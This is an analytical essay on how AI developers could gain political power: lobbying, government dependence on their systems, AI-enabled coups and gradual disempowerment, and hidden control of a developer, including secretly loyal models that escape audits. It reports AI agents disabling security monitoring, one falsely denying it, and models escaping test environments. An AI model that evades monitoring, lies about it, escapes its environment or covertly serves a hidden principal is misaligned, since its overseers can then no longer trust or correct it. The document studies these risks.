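This is less secret than Keel's hidden votes at Fernhill, because the network's largest donors are public and only the recipients are obscure. By contrast, Public First's super PACs report their spending, but Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and in the spring Anthropic was the only one anyone had disclosed. If Keel wanted to influence an election unnoticed, a nonprofit like Public First Action would suit him better than a Delaware shell company that handles payments to advertisers.

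### Lobbying and hiring

Organizations pay lobbyists who know both the subject and the people in office. These lobbyists give their employers meetings, early warning of new bills, and the chance to suggest wording while a bill is still easy to change.

The lobbying sums are small next to the election spending. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying to $2.2 million in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.5 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million. Leading the Future spent more against Alex Bores than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in those six months.

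Lobbying then rose again. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a jump in spending across the major AI companies that quarter, as both parties criticised the industry and regulation began to look more likely. Rising spending is evidence of effort, but Carpenter and Moss would still ask whether any policy changed.

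Companies and governments also hire each other's former employees. The best-known evidence on what former government employees sell comes from a 2012 study by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, who found that American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about legislation, so clients must have been paying partly for access to that senator.

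An official who hopes for a job at Fernhill may also go easy on the company years before it offers one, and this would leave no record. But a ban on moves between regulators and developers would force regulators to rely on Fernhill for expertise, because few people understand how developers train these models, and most of them learned it at a developer.

Not all former politicians support light regulation. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, for example, is one of the leaders of Public First Action.

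### Officials' reliance on what companies know

Suppose the licensing agency wants every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities before release. Its staff have never run such a test, so they ask Fernhill, which has. Fernhill's engineers honestly describe their own method, and the agency writes it into the rule. A rival that tests in a different and perhaps better way must now switch to Fernhill's method, though nobody has bribed or threatened anyone.

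*Law Proofing the Future* describes this problem in general terms. Lawmakers know they lack expertise and seek it, but the dominant companies that supply it have a stake in what lawmakers decide. Some scholars also worry about "information capture", in which well-resourced companies gain an advantage by submitting more technical material than anyone else can.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the written comments that US agencies invite from the public. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups. Universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources.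 Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone enable information capture.

This is good news about one route, but a count of citations can't include what a company says in a private meeting. It also counts a published paper, which the agency could have found itself, the same as a fact only the company knows. A regulator without the legal power to demand such facts would be worse off than METR, which at least saw the evidence Anthropic redacted.

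A company's comments may not change a rule even when they reach the right officials. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. The analyst argues that agencies mention comments to protect their rules in court. But other research that Tran and colleagues review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

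### When the state runs on a developer's systems

In September 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US federal government, announced an agreement with OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that the agreement halves the price of using ChatGPT for government buyers until the end of 2028, with no minimum purchase. Taxpayers save money, and agencies are free to buy from someone else. A discount like this can still lead to dependence, because staff learn one system and programmers build other software around it.

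The tax office, for example, pays Fernhill $100 million a year for a service that a competitor offers for $80 million. Switching would save the office $100 million over a five-year contract but cost $150 million in new software and retraining, so it stays. Fernhill could raise its price to $110 million a year before leaving made financial sense.

The government's dependence on Fernhill matters more than the extra $10 million a year. If Fernhill breaks the licensing law, the obvious penalty is to suspend its licence, but then the tax office can't send refunds. Ministers will look for a milder penalty without Vera having to threaten anyone. She has also spent nothing to gain this influence, since the government has been paying her.

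This doesn't give Fernhill control of the government. Fernhill can halt the tax office but can't set tax rates, just as Orrin can halt Fernhill without running it. Fernhill also depends on the state, which is its largest customer and can change the law. American presidents can already order companies to prioritise national defence contracts.

A government that acts early can make it easier to leave an AI developer later. It can split its work between two developers, require software that works with either, or keep an open-weight model running on its own computers. The last option poses a political problem for the US government because the best open-weight model is Chinese.

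### Whether public hostility is enough

One optimistic reading of the midterms is that the public dislikes AI too much for the industry to buy political power. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community.

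Newsweek also rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats as AI "boosters". This is weaker evidence, because Republicans in Congress tend to support data centres, so the figure means little without the share of boosters among those who kept their seats.

Most of these channels don't depend on voters, which weakens the optimistic view. People can see a data centre, and a town can vote on it, but nobody votes on which test a licensing agency adopts or which company's software the tax office runs on. AI as a whole was also a minor issue for most people as recently as June, when Rogelberg reported that it ranked 29th of 39 in a survey of voters' concerns. In Peltzman's terms, politicians would lose many votes by favouring the industry on data centres, but hardly any by favouring it on testing standards.

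Hostile voters can still affect the quieter channels indirectly, by electing legislators who can hold hearings, pay for technical staff at the agencies, and require a second supplier in government contracts. This works less well against dependence than against lobbying, because a new legislature can ignore a lobbyist on its first day but may need years to replace the tax office's software. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence that AI companies couldn't buy the Congress they wanted, but we can infer little from them about what the companies could get from an agency.

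Competition between developers helped the public too. Bores had millions of dollars in support because Anthropic and OpenAI's backers wanted different laws, and Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future began as a response to Anthropic's support for state regulation. If Fernhill had no serious rivals, its opponents would have to raise their money from the households that stand to lose $6 each.

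## How AI could replace the people whom power depends on

Money and contracts might get Vera a favourable law or a lenient regulator, but other people still have to carry out her decisions. Suppose Fernhill's software runs the tax office, and Vera wants to delay refunds to everyone who donated to her political opponents. People would have to match the donor lists to the tax records and write the code, and testers and support staff would see the effects. Any of them could refuse, but if AI systems did all of this work, Vera might only have to give the order.

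### The argument from lost cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made this argument about whole countries in their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*. It has four steps:

1. Nobody can rule a country or run a large company alone. Rulers need soldiers and officials, and executives need employees.
2. These people can refuse, so leaders avoid orders that too many of them would reject.
3. AI systems could come to do most of their work, including fighting.
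4. AI systems would obey whoever controls them.

If all four are true, a leader could seize power, or keep it illegally, with very few willing helpers. Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state and military officers, and about the executives of AI developers, who would have the most capable systems first. They consider both AI that openly obeys one leader and AI with a secret loyalty, meaning a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group.

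The fewer people an order needs, the more likely they are all to obey. If an order needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing regardless of what the others do, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it needs only 20 people, the chance is about 82%. In reality, people often refuse because others have, leaders pick obedient people for their worst orders, and a single refusal seldom stops a plan. Still, a leader who needs 20 helpers can choose them far more carefully than one who needs 1,000.

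### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody tries to take it. People steer governments and companies openly by voting and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible influence people have because governments and companies need their work may matter more. Labour receives about 60% of US national income. States also need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights.

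A government that collects 100 a year, 60 of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy, loses 5 in a month-long general strike. If automation shrinks that 60 to 6, and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, the same strike costs it 0.5. The government then has much less reason to listen to strikers, even though it hasn't passed any law against striking.

Kulveit and colleagues think one obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, could make the political problem worse, because people would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them. People would then have to rely on elections to protect them, with little economic leverage to help.

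In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) put more emphasis on the incentives of powerful people. They expect large companies to stop hiring junior office staff, then replace increasingly senior employees until some companies keep only their top executives. Governments would lose the financial reason to educate people who will never earn a taxable wage. To show that technology can change how many people power depends on, they retell an argument about ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. Iron allowed rulers to arm a large part of the population, and power became more widely shared.

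The three accounts differ in the following ways:

| | AI-enabled coup | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does anyone intend it? | Yes, a small group sets out to take power | Powerful people follow their incentives, without needing a plot | Nobody has to |
| How fast is it? | Possibly sudden, once AI can do enough of the work | Probably gradual, as companies and states stop investing in people | Gradual, even without a jump in AI's abilities |
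| Who ends up in control? | The small group | Owners of AI and other capital, at least for a while | Possibly AI systems, while people hold office in name |

Each account could be wrong about who ends up in control, even if the rest of it is right. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use people to keep it in check. An AI system with its own goals could then take power from the person who used it to carry out the coup.

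*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts have a weakness too, since they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. But a slow loss gives people time to interrupt it while they can still vote and strike, and American voters have already rejected most of the data centres put to a ballot. Kulveit and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which makes each later attempt to resist harder. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that people will wait until resistance is hopeless.

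### How well refusal has worked

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. An elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his army against protesters. His superiors replaced him, a military court jailed him, and his former army helped clear Tiananmen Square anyway.

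Refusal works best when many people refuse together and their leader can't quickly replace them. The same is true in companies. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. But the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

AI would weaken a check on power that already fails often, which is people's ability to refuse orders. People have cooperated with terrible orders throughout history, and soldiers have overthrown elected governments as well as defended them. Replacing soldiers with obedient machines could prevent a mutiny against a legitimate government. The argument for relying on people who can refuse is strongest when the leader giving the orders is breaking the law.

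### How much of the work AI can do

AI can't yet run a government department or a large company by itself. Even the leading models fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's trials, described earlier. AI does better at well-defined research tasks, as METR found at Anthropic, but running a tax office also means dealing with missing records, angry taxpayers and unclear new laws.

AI is further behind at physical work. Drago and Laine expect robotics to be the main bottleneck in transforming the physical world. A ruler needs people to make arrests, guard prisons and repair vehicles. Drones have done much of the killing in Ukraine, but crews have still had to launch and maintain them.

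A leader may only have to automate the work of the people most likely to refuse, and choose the rest for their loyalty. If Fernhill cuts its staff from 3,000 to 30, Vera can interview all 30, pay them enormous salaries and dismiss anyone she doubts. There would also be fewer insiders who could reveal what she was doing.

But each of those 30 people would have more leverage than before. If nobody else can keep Fernhill's data centres running, ten of them could shut the company down. Partial automation therefore weakens the people AI can replace and strengthens those it can't. A coup could become feasible well before AI can do every job, but only if the remaining jobs are easy to fill with loyal people.

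### Whether rivals would stop a coup

The government has an army and Vera doesn't, and Orrin can still cut off Fernhill's computing power. If competitors' models are only a few months behind, courts, opposition parties and the armed forces can use AI nearly as good as hers. Davidson and his co-authors worry most about a group with exclusive access to the strongest systems, and they want several independent institutions to share that access. A head of government who already commands an army would be better placed than Vera to misuse AI.

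Drago and Laine think AI's overall effect on military coups is uncertain. An army of AI systems would make a coup easier because fewer people would need to go along with an order. But software could also make a coup harder by enforcing who is allowed to give orders, which human armies leave partly to custom. A colonel without the right permissions would probably find it harder to seize power, while a president who holds those permissions legally would probably find it easier to stay in office illegally.

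Rivalry could speed up the slower routes. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries to hand more of their defence and administration to AI because they fear falling behind rivals. Companies face the same pressure from competitors. A world with ten evenly matched developers would be safer from a coup by any one of them, but it could also automate sooner, because any country or company that kept people in jobs that AI did better would lose ground to those that didn't.

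### Whether AI systems could refuse instead

The argument fails if AI systems reliably refuse the orders that people would have refused. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train their models not to help with coups, and Anthropic is trying something similar. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

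Refusal by AI models could work better than human refusal in one respect. A leader can usually find a few officials among 1,000 who will do anything, but wouldn't find any such exceptions among 1,000 copies of a model that reliably refuses.

The copies would also share any weakness, so a false story that persuades one could persuade them all. Vera could also split her plan into tasks that each look harmless, with one copy matching names and another sorting a list of accounts for "extra checks". People can fall for this too, but they talk to colleagues and remember earlier strange requests, which can help them connect the tasks.

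A larger problem is that whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals. Xu's superiors had to find another general, but Fernhill could train a more obedient version of its model and switch every customer to it overnight. *Claude's Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models, and a model that a developer builds for an army might follow different rules. AI refusals therefore limit Vera only if she needs other people's agreement to change the training.

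Even a model that nobody could tamper with would have to decide which orders are unlawful. That is easy when a president orders troops to shoot protesters, but much harder if two candidates both claim to have won an election and the courts are divided. A model that refused too readily would let its own judgment, or its developer's, block the decisions of elected governments.

### What oil states show

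No government has yet replaced its citizens' labour with AI, but some governments get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work. The resource curse is the theory that natural wealth, especially oil, harms a country's politics and economy. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, pay supporters and fund the police, and so needs the public's consent less.

Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. In his data, which start in 1960, no country with a high oil and gas income successfully became democratic. He cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Researchers have not settled whether oil also damages existing democracies, partly because few of them have much oil.

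Researchers also disagree about the reason. The explanation closest to the AI argument is that people who pay taxes demand more from their government. Ross describes supporting evidence from a field experiment in an Indonesian district, where people monitored officials more after a treatment about taxation but not after one about a windfall. Comparisons between countries also support this explanation, but that evidence is fragile.

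Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, reject the theory. They object that most studies compare oil countries with other countries, which assumes that Venezuela without oil would have developed like Denmark. Haber and Menaldo instead followed major oil and mineral exporters from before these countries became large producers, in some cases from the early nineteenth century, and compared them with similar neighbours, such as Venezuela with Colombia. They found that dependence on oil or minerals had no effect on how democratic a country was.

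Andersen and Ross replied that this result holds only up to the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. After governments nationalised the industry and collected the profits themselves, Andersen and Ross find a clear curse. Ross both reviewed this dispute and took part in it, but his explanation fits the theory, since oil can't free a ruler from taxpayers if someone else keeps the profits. For AI, this suggests asking whether the government or the developer would collect the income. If Fernhill kept nearly all of it, the government would still need other taxpayers, though it might also have to worry about Fernhill's power.

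A country's earlier institutions seem to matter a great deal. Masi and Ricciuti found that the effect of oil discoveries varies between countries, and Drago and Laine cite this as evidence that strong democracies escape the harm. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found signs of a resource curse when they left earlier pro-democratic institutions out of the analysis.

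Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign, but this is hard to interpret on its own because countries with similar revenue shares can differ greatly. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Yet Norway is a wealthy democracy with savings of more than $300,000 per person, while Congo is one of the poorest countries in the world. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil.

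In Guyana, a newer case, ExxonMobil found large offshore oil deposits in 2015. In 2020 the governing party lost an election and refused to leave office for five months. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026) concludes that the causes were winner-take-all elections in an ethnically divided country and parties with little commitment to democracy, not oil. The study covers only the early years of the boom, but it is a reason not to attribute every political crisis in a newly rich country to its new wealth. It would be just as easy to blame AI for political crises that have other causes.

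The most useful comparison for the AI argument may be between two dictatorships, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. They had similar resource income per person, and each had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 in 2010. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains such differences by whether an organised mass movement threatened to take over the central government. Rulers who faced such a threat spent oil money on schools and clinics to win people over. In the 15 years after a threat began, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states without one.

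These rulers could have tried repression instead, but Eibl and Hertog note that security forces may defect when ordered to repress the public. AI soldiers and police could remove that risk, and with it one of the main reasons to fund clinics. Oil wealth never removed the risk of defection, because even the richest oil states needed human soldiers and police. Drago and Laine add that a ruler who has bought off the public can always return to repression. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic about existing programmes, because cutting them gives the opposition something to organise around. But this protects the programmes only if the opposition can threaten the ruler.

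## Ways control of a developer could be hidden

So far, Vera has decided what Fernhill does with its money, its contracts and its AI workforce. But someone else could make those decisions while she remains chief executive in name. A hidden controller could own shares through nominees, supply something Fernhill can't operate without, recruit or threaten its executives, give the company secret orders on behalf of a state, or influence what its model learns to do. These routes differ in how much power they give, how many people have to know about them, and what evidence they leave.

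### Owning shares through nominees

Keel secretly directs three funds that hold 60 of Fernhill's 100 votes, which gives him the most complete form of hidden control. He can replace the board, and through it he can replace the chief executive and set the budget and the rules for the model's behaviour. He also receives his share of any profits. The international bank BCCI secretly owned an American bank in this way, through nominees who held the shares on its behalf.

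Few people have to know about the arrangement. Each fund manager needs to know how Keel wants the fund to vote, but not that he also directs the other two funds. Vera may not know that he exists.

A nominee can be a relative or business associate rather than a professional. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a report by FATF and the Egmont Group, two international bodies that work against money laundering, describes such informal nominees, including spouses and children. If Keel's brother holds shares for him, they may never put the arrangement in writing. But the brother is the legal owner, and if they quarrel, Keel can't easily enforce the arrangement without revealing it to a court. A written agreement would protect Keel better, but someone could find it.

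Keel can also put several companies between himself and the shares. The rulebook of the CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, describes a company that bought a power generator. The seller belonged to a company in the Cayman Islands, which had links to a foundation in Panama. The man who owned 95% of the buyer was a beneficiary of the foundation, as was his spouse. Someone who checked only the direct owners of the buyer and the seller would have seen an ordinary purchase.

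Payments are usually the best evidence, because Keel has to pay for the shares and will want the profits. Banks and tax authorities can see some of these payments. The funds' votes are weaker evidence. If three independent funds each had a 90% chance of supporting whatever was best for Fernhill's share price, all three would vote the same way about 73% of the time. They would agree on ten votes in a row about 4% of the time, so about four in a hundred companies with independent funds like these would look suspicious.

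Nominees also have legitimate uses. The Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) gives the example of investors who have the right to appoint a director to represent them. The paper calls for a government authority to hold the names of whoever appointed the director and of that party's beneficial owners. Countries are still adapting to tougher international standards on nominees. According to CFATF's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024), the first assessment of a Caribbean member under the new standards was due in November 2026.

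### Supplying what the developer needs

Suppose Fernhill borrows $20 billion and promises the lender that it will keep at least $2 billion in cash. After a bad quarter, it has only $1.5 billion. The lender can now demand the whole loan back, which would bankrupt Fernhill, but it offers to wait if Vera appoints the lender's candidate as head of research. Outsiders see the appointment but don't see that the lender asked for it.

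A customer that provides most of Fernhill's revenue could make a similar demand, as could Orrin, which supplies Fernhill's computing power. Either would then be able to veto Fernhill's decisions, and perhaps help make them, without owning shares.

The best evidence about real agreements of this kind comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission. The agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships, including confidential documents. Staff found that the terms varied, but that:

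- At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of the developer's important decisions, and at least one let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer.
- At least one effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model by itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.
- At least one let the companies exchange employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company.
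- In at least one case, the cloud company saw weekly data on the developer's revenue trends.

The partnerships also required the developers to spend much of the investment they received on their partner's cloud services, which makes it harder for the developers to leave. A partner has even more leverage if it could manage without the developer. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that his company had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

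None of this shows that a cloud company controlled a developer. The FTC staff noted that the companies had used their consultation rights to different extents, and that some of these rights could affect a developer's daily operations more than others. Anthropic also had two large cloud partners, Amazon and Google, so it could turn to one if the other made unreasonable demands. The companies' information only goes up to September 2024, and they may have changed the terms since.

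Dependence is hard to keep completely secret because executives, lawyers and finance staff on both sides have to know about it. The public usually knows about the partnership, but not its terms. The published version of the FTC report has many passages blacked out. Fernhill's board and financial auditors can read its contracts, as can a regulator with the power to demand them.

But the contracts record only what Orrin is allowed to do. To find out whether Orrin has started deciding what Fernhill does, beyond being able to halt it, an investigator would need the messages in which Fernhill's managers ask Orrin for permission.

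### Recruiting or threatening executives

Keel could pay or blackmail Vera instead of buying shares. He would then control any decision she can make alone, which in a company run by its founder may be nearly all of them. But she would still have to give the board believable reasons for her decisions, and Keel would lose his influence if the board dismissed her.

If Keel bribes or blackmails Vera, only the two of them have to know. A bribe leaves evidence, such as payments, gifts or an unexplained rise in her wealth. Blackmail may leave almost none, because both of them want to keep the secret. Colleagues might notice that Vera has started making strange decisions, but this would be weak evidence, since honest executives make them too.

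A criminal case at OpenAI shows what kinds of traces investigators look for, although it concerns alleged spying by an engineer rather than control by an executive. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device on about September 30 behind a television in a conference room where executives often discussed research, strategy and dealings with governments. Someone had installed it two days earlier. Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, though he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

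Prosecutors also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential documents (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). The FBI arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia (ABC News, *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say*, 2026). His wife and son did leave, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought their tickets (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

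These are accusations, and the case was still in progress in early December. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the court had released the defendant on a $1 million bond and that prosecutors wanted him back in custody.

If the allegations are true, the operation left behind evidence that included a device, video footage, file uploads and a payment for plane tickets. Controlling an executive could leave much less evidence. Vera already has permission to enter the conference room and read the files, so nothing on the cameras or in the access logs would look unusual. The recordings could also help someone gain control, since a person who hears executives' private conversations may learn whom to recruit and what would embarrass them.

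### Secret orders from a state

Unlike a private controller, a state can order Fernhill to do something and make it a crime to tell anyone. The people who know may also feel that they are obeying the law, which makes them less likely to talk.

Many secret orders don't give the state control of a developer. If a court orders Fernhill to hand over one terrorism suspect's messages, the company still makes its own important decisions. But if an intelligence agency told Fernhill which political answers its model should give, or decided which countries could buy the model, the state would control Fernhill on those matters while Vera appeared to be responsible for them.

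At least one executive has to know about such an order, along with the officials who issued it and usually some lawyers. Engineers who carry it out will know what they are changing, but perhaps not why. In 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. According to Reuters, Yahoo's chief executive and its top lawyer asked the email engineers to write the program without involving the company's security team. The security team found it within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. Yahoo called the report misleading.

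Outsiders can also see a company's response to a secret order. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that its customers stored online. British law bars companies from revealing such orders. Two weeks later, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online storage to new customers in Britain. It did not confirm that it had received an order.

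Apple could signal that something had happened because the public can see when it withdraws a feature. An order to change how Fernhill trains its model might have no effect that customers would notice. Judges or legislators who supervise the intelligence services might see the order, if the law requires the services to show it to them. In a country without independent supervision, the company's staff may be the only people who could object.

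### Influencing what the model does

Someone who can influence the model may not need to control the company that makes it. Fernhill's model might advise ministers, write software for banks and help to train its own successor. If it secretly favoured Keel in this work, he would gain influence over organisations he owns no part of.

An AI model has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls that person or group the "principal", which could be a hostile state, an executive at the AI company or some other powerful actor. The paper distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as a published rule that tells a model to follow its developer's instructions. Customers, journalists and governments can object to an open loyalty because they know about it. Forethought's *A Research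 Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally, so an accidental bias doesn't count.

Two incidents with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show why this distinction matters. In May 2025, someone changed Grok's standing instructions to make it give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorised and bypassed the company's review process. xAI then began publishing the instructions. The incident suggests that one person with the right access can briefly decide what a chatbot tells its users, whatever the owner wants.

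In July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own, as The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* reports. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying $22.50 for a month's access and reproducing the behaviour on the first attempt. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model had no opinion of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and searched for the company's or Musk's views to align itself with them. If that is right, nobody intended the behaviour and it wasn't a secret loyalty. Outsiders caught it within days because Grok displayed its searches. If the model had learned the same preference in training and had not needed to search, they would have had much less evidence of it.

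A secret loyalty trained into a model is harder to detect than one written in its instructions, because anyone with access can read the text of the instructions, but nobody can read a loyalty directly from the billions of numbers that training changes inside the model. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have trained experimental models whose secret loyalties escape audits that examine only a model's answers. No one has publicly shown that a developer has deliberately released such a model.

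The number of people who must know about a secret loyalty in an AI model is probably falling. In April 2025, *AI-enabled coups* said that putting one into a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because the training would take a lot of technical work. It also said this protection would weaken as AI systems took over human researchers' work. AI now does much more of that work than it did then.

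A secret loyalty could also outlast every other form of control. If a court seized Keel's shares, his nominees would lose their votes at once, but the model would keep favouring him until someone found and removed the loyalty. If the model helped to build the next one, it might also pass the loyalty on. This is why *AI-enabled coups* recommends auditing the data and code used in training, as well as the finished models.

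Several kinds of records could help to show whether someone had tampered with Fernhill's model:

- every version of the document that describes how the model should behave
- a log of changes to its instructions and training code, with the names of the people who made and approved them
- the source of each set of training data
- a list of all training runs, which an investigator could compare with Orrin's bills for computing power

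Orrin's bills are especially useful because Vera can't edit them. Someone who controls Fernhill may be able to alter its internal logs, so copies held outside the company are more reliable.

### When the controller is an AI system

An AI system could also come to control Fernhill without serving Keel or anyone else. Vera and her board might have stopped overruling the model, as in the earlier example, or the model might have goals that nobody intended and shape its advice to advance them. Unlike the five human routes, this could happen without anyone knowing, so there might be nobody to confess or leak it, and there would be no bribes or nominees to trace.

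Investigators would have to compare the model's recommendations with Fernhill's decisions. Suppose managers rejected 30 of every 100 recommendations in the first year but only 1 of every 100 in the third year. The model may have improved, or the managers may have stopped checking. Fernhill could learn more by asking a separate group to make some of the same decisions without seeing the model's advice. If that group often had good reasons to choose differently, the managers were probably deferring too much to the model.

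In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team, and that another had removed a monitoring tool and then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said both agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring, and that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation.

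This falls far short of controlling a company. The agents were doing internal coding tasks, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe. Neither agent chose OpenAI's executives, set its budget or decided how the company would train its next model. People at OpenAI also found out about the incidents and could respond.

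AI developers don't always notice in time what their models are doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments before the models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27. If an AI system ever gained control of a developer, the developer's monitoring logs would be some of the most important evidence, so even a harmless habit of switching monitoring off is worth correcting.

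### How the five routes compare

Someone who secretly controls a developer can combine several methods. Keel could own Orrin through nominees, use its contract to pressure Vera, and have her approve a change to the model's training. Each added method would give him more power but also create more records and usually involve more people who could expose him.

| Route | What the controller gains | Who must know | What trace it leaves | Who could see the trace |
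| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership through nominees | The power to choose the board, and a share of the profits | The controller and each nominee | Payments for shares, profits passed on, side agreements, matching votes | Banks, tax authorities, officials who can demand ownership records |
| Dependence on a lender, customer or supplier | A veto, inside information and sometimes a say in decisions | Executives and lawyers on both sides | Contracts, loan waivers, requests for permission | The board, financial auditors, regulators who can demand documents |
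| A recruited or threatened executive | Whatever that executive can decide | Possibly only the controller and the executive | Payments, gifts, travel and messages, but perhaps very little after a threat | Colleagues, banks, counterintelligence officers |
| Secret orders from a state | Obedience on the matters the orders cover | Officials, at least one executive, usually lawyers and some engineers | The orders, changes to software, withdrawn products | Judges and legislators who supervise the agencies, the company's security staff |
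| Influence over the model | Influence wherever people use the model | Whoever changes its training or instructions, which may take fewer people as AI does more of the work | Change logs, training data and code, computing bills, the model's behaviour | Engineers, outside auditors with enough access, sometimes ordinary users |

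## Two companies whose real owners were hidden

The best-documented cases of hidden ownership are a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which the CIA owned for almost half a century, and a large Washington bank, which a foreign bank owned for almost nine years. In both cases, officials heard early on who the real owner was but couldn't prove it.

### Crypto AG

American intelligence influenced Crypto AG long before buying it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post investigation, traces the relationship to a dinner in Washington in 1951. There, Crypto's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with his old friend William Friedman, an American codebreaker, to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1960 the CIA paid Hagelin $855,000 to renew the agreement and began paying him $70,000 a year. By 1967 Crypto was selling an electronic machine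 with inner workings designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency.

So before anyone secretly bought a share in the company, the United States already had a paid ally running it, and it depended on American technology. But the arrangement relied on one man who was nearly 80, and the CIA worried that he would die or sell to someone else. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, agreed to buy the company from him for about $5.75 million, each paying half.

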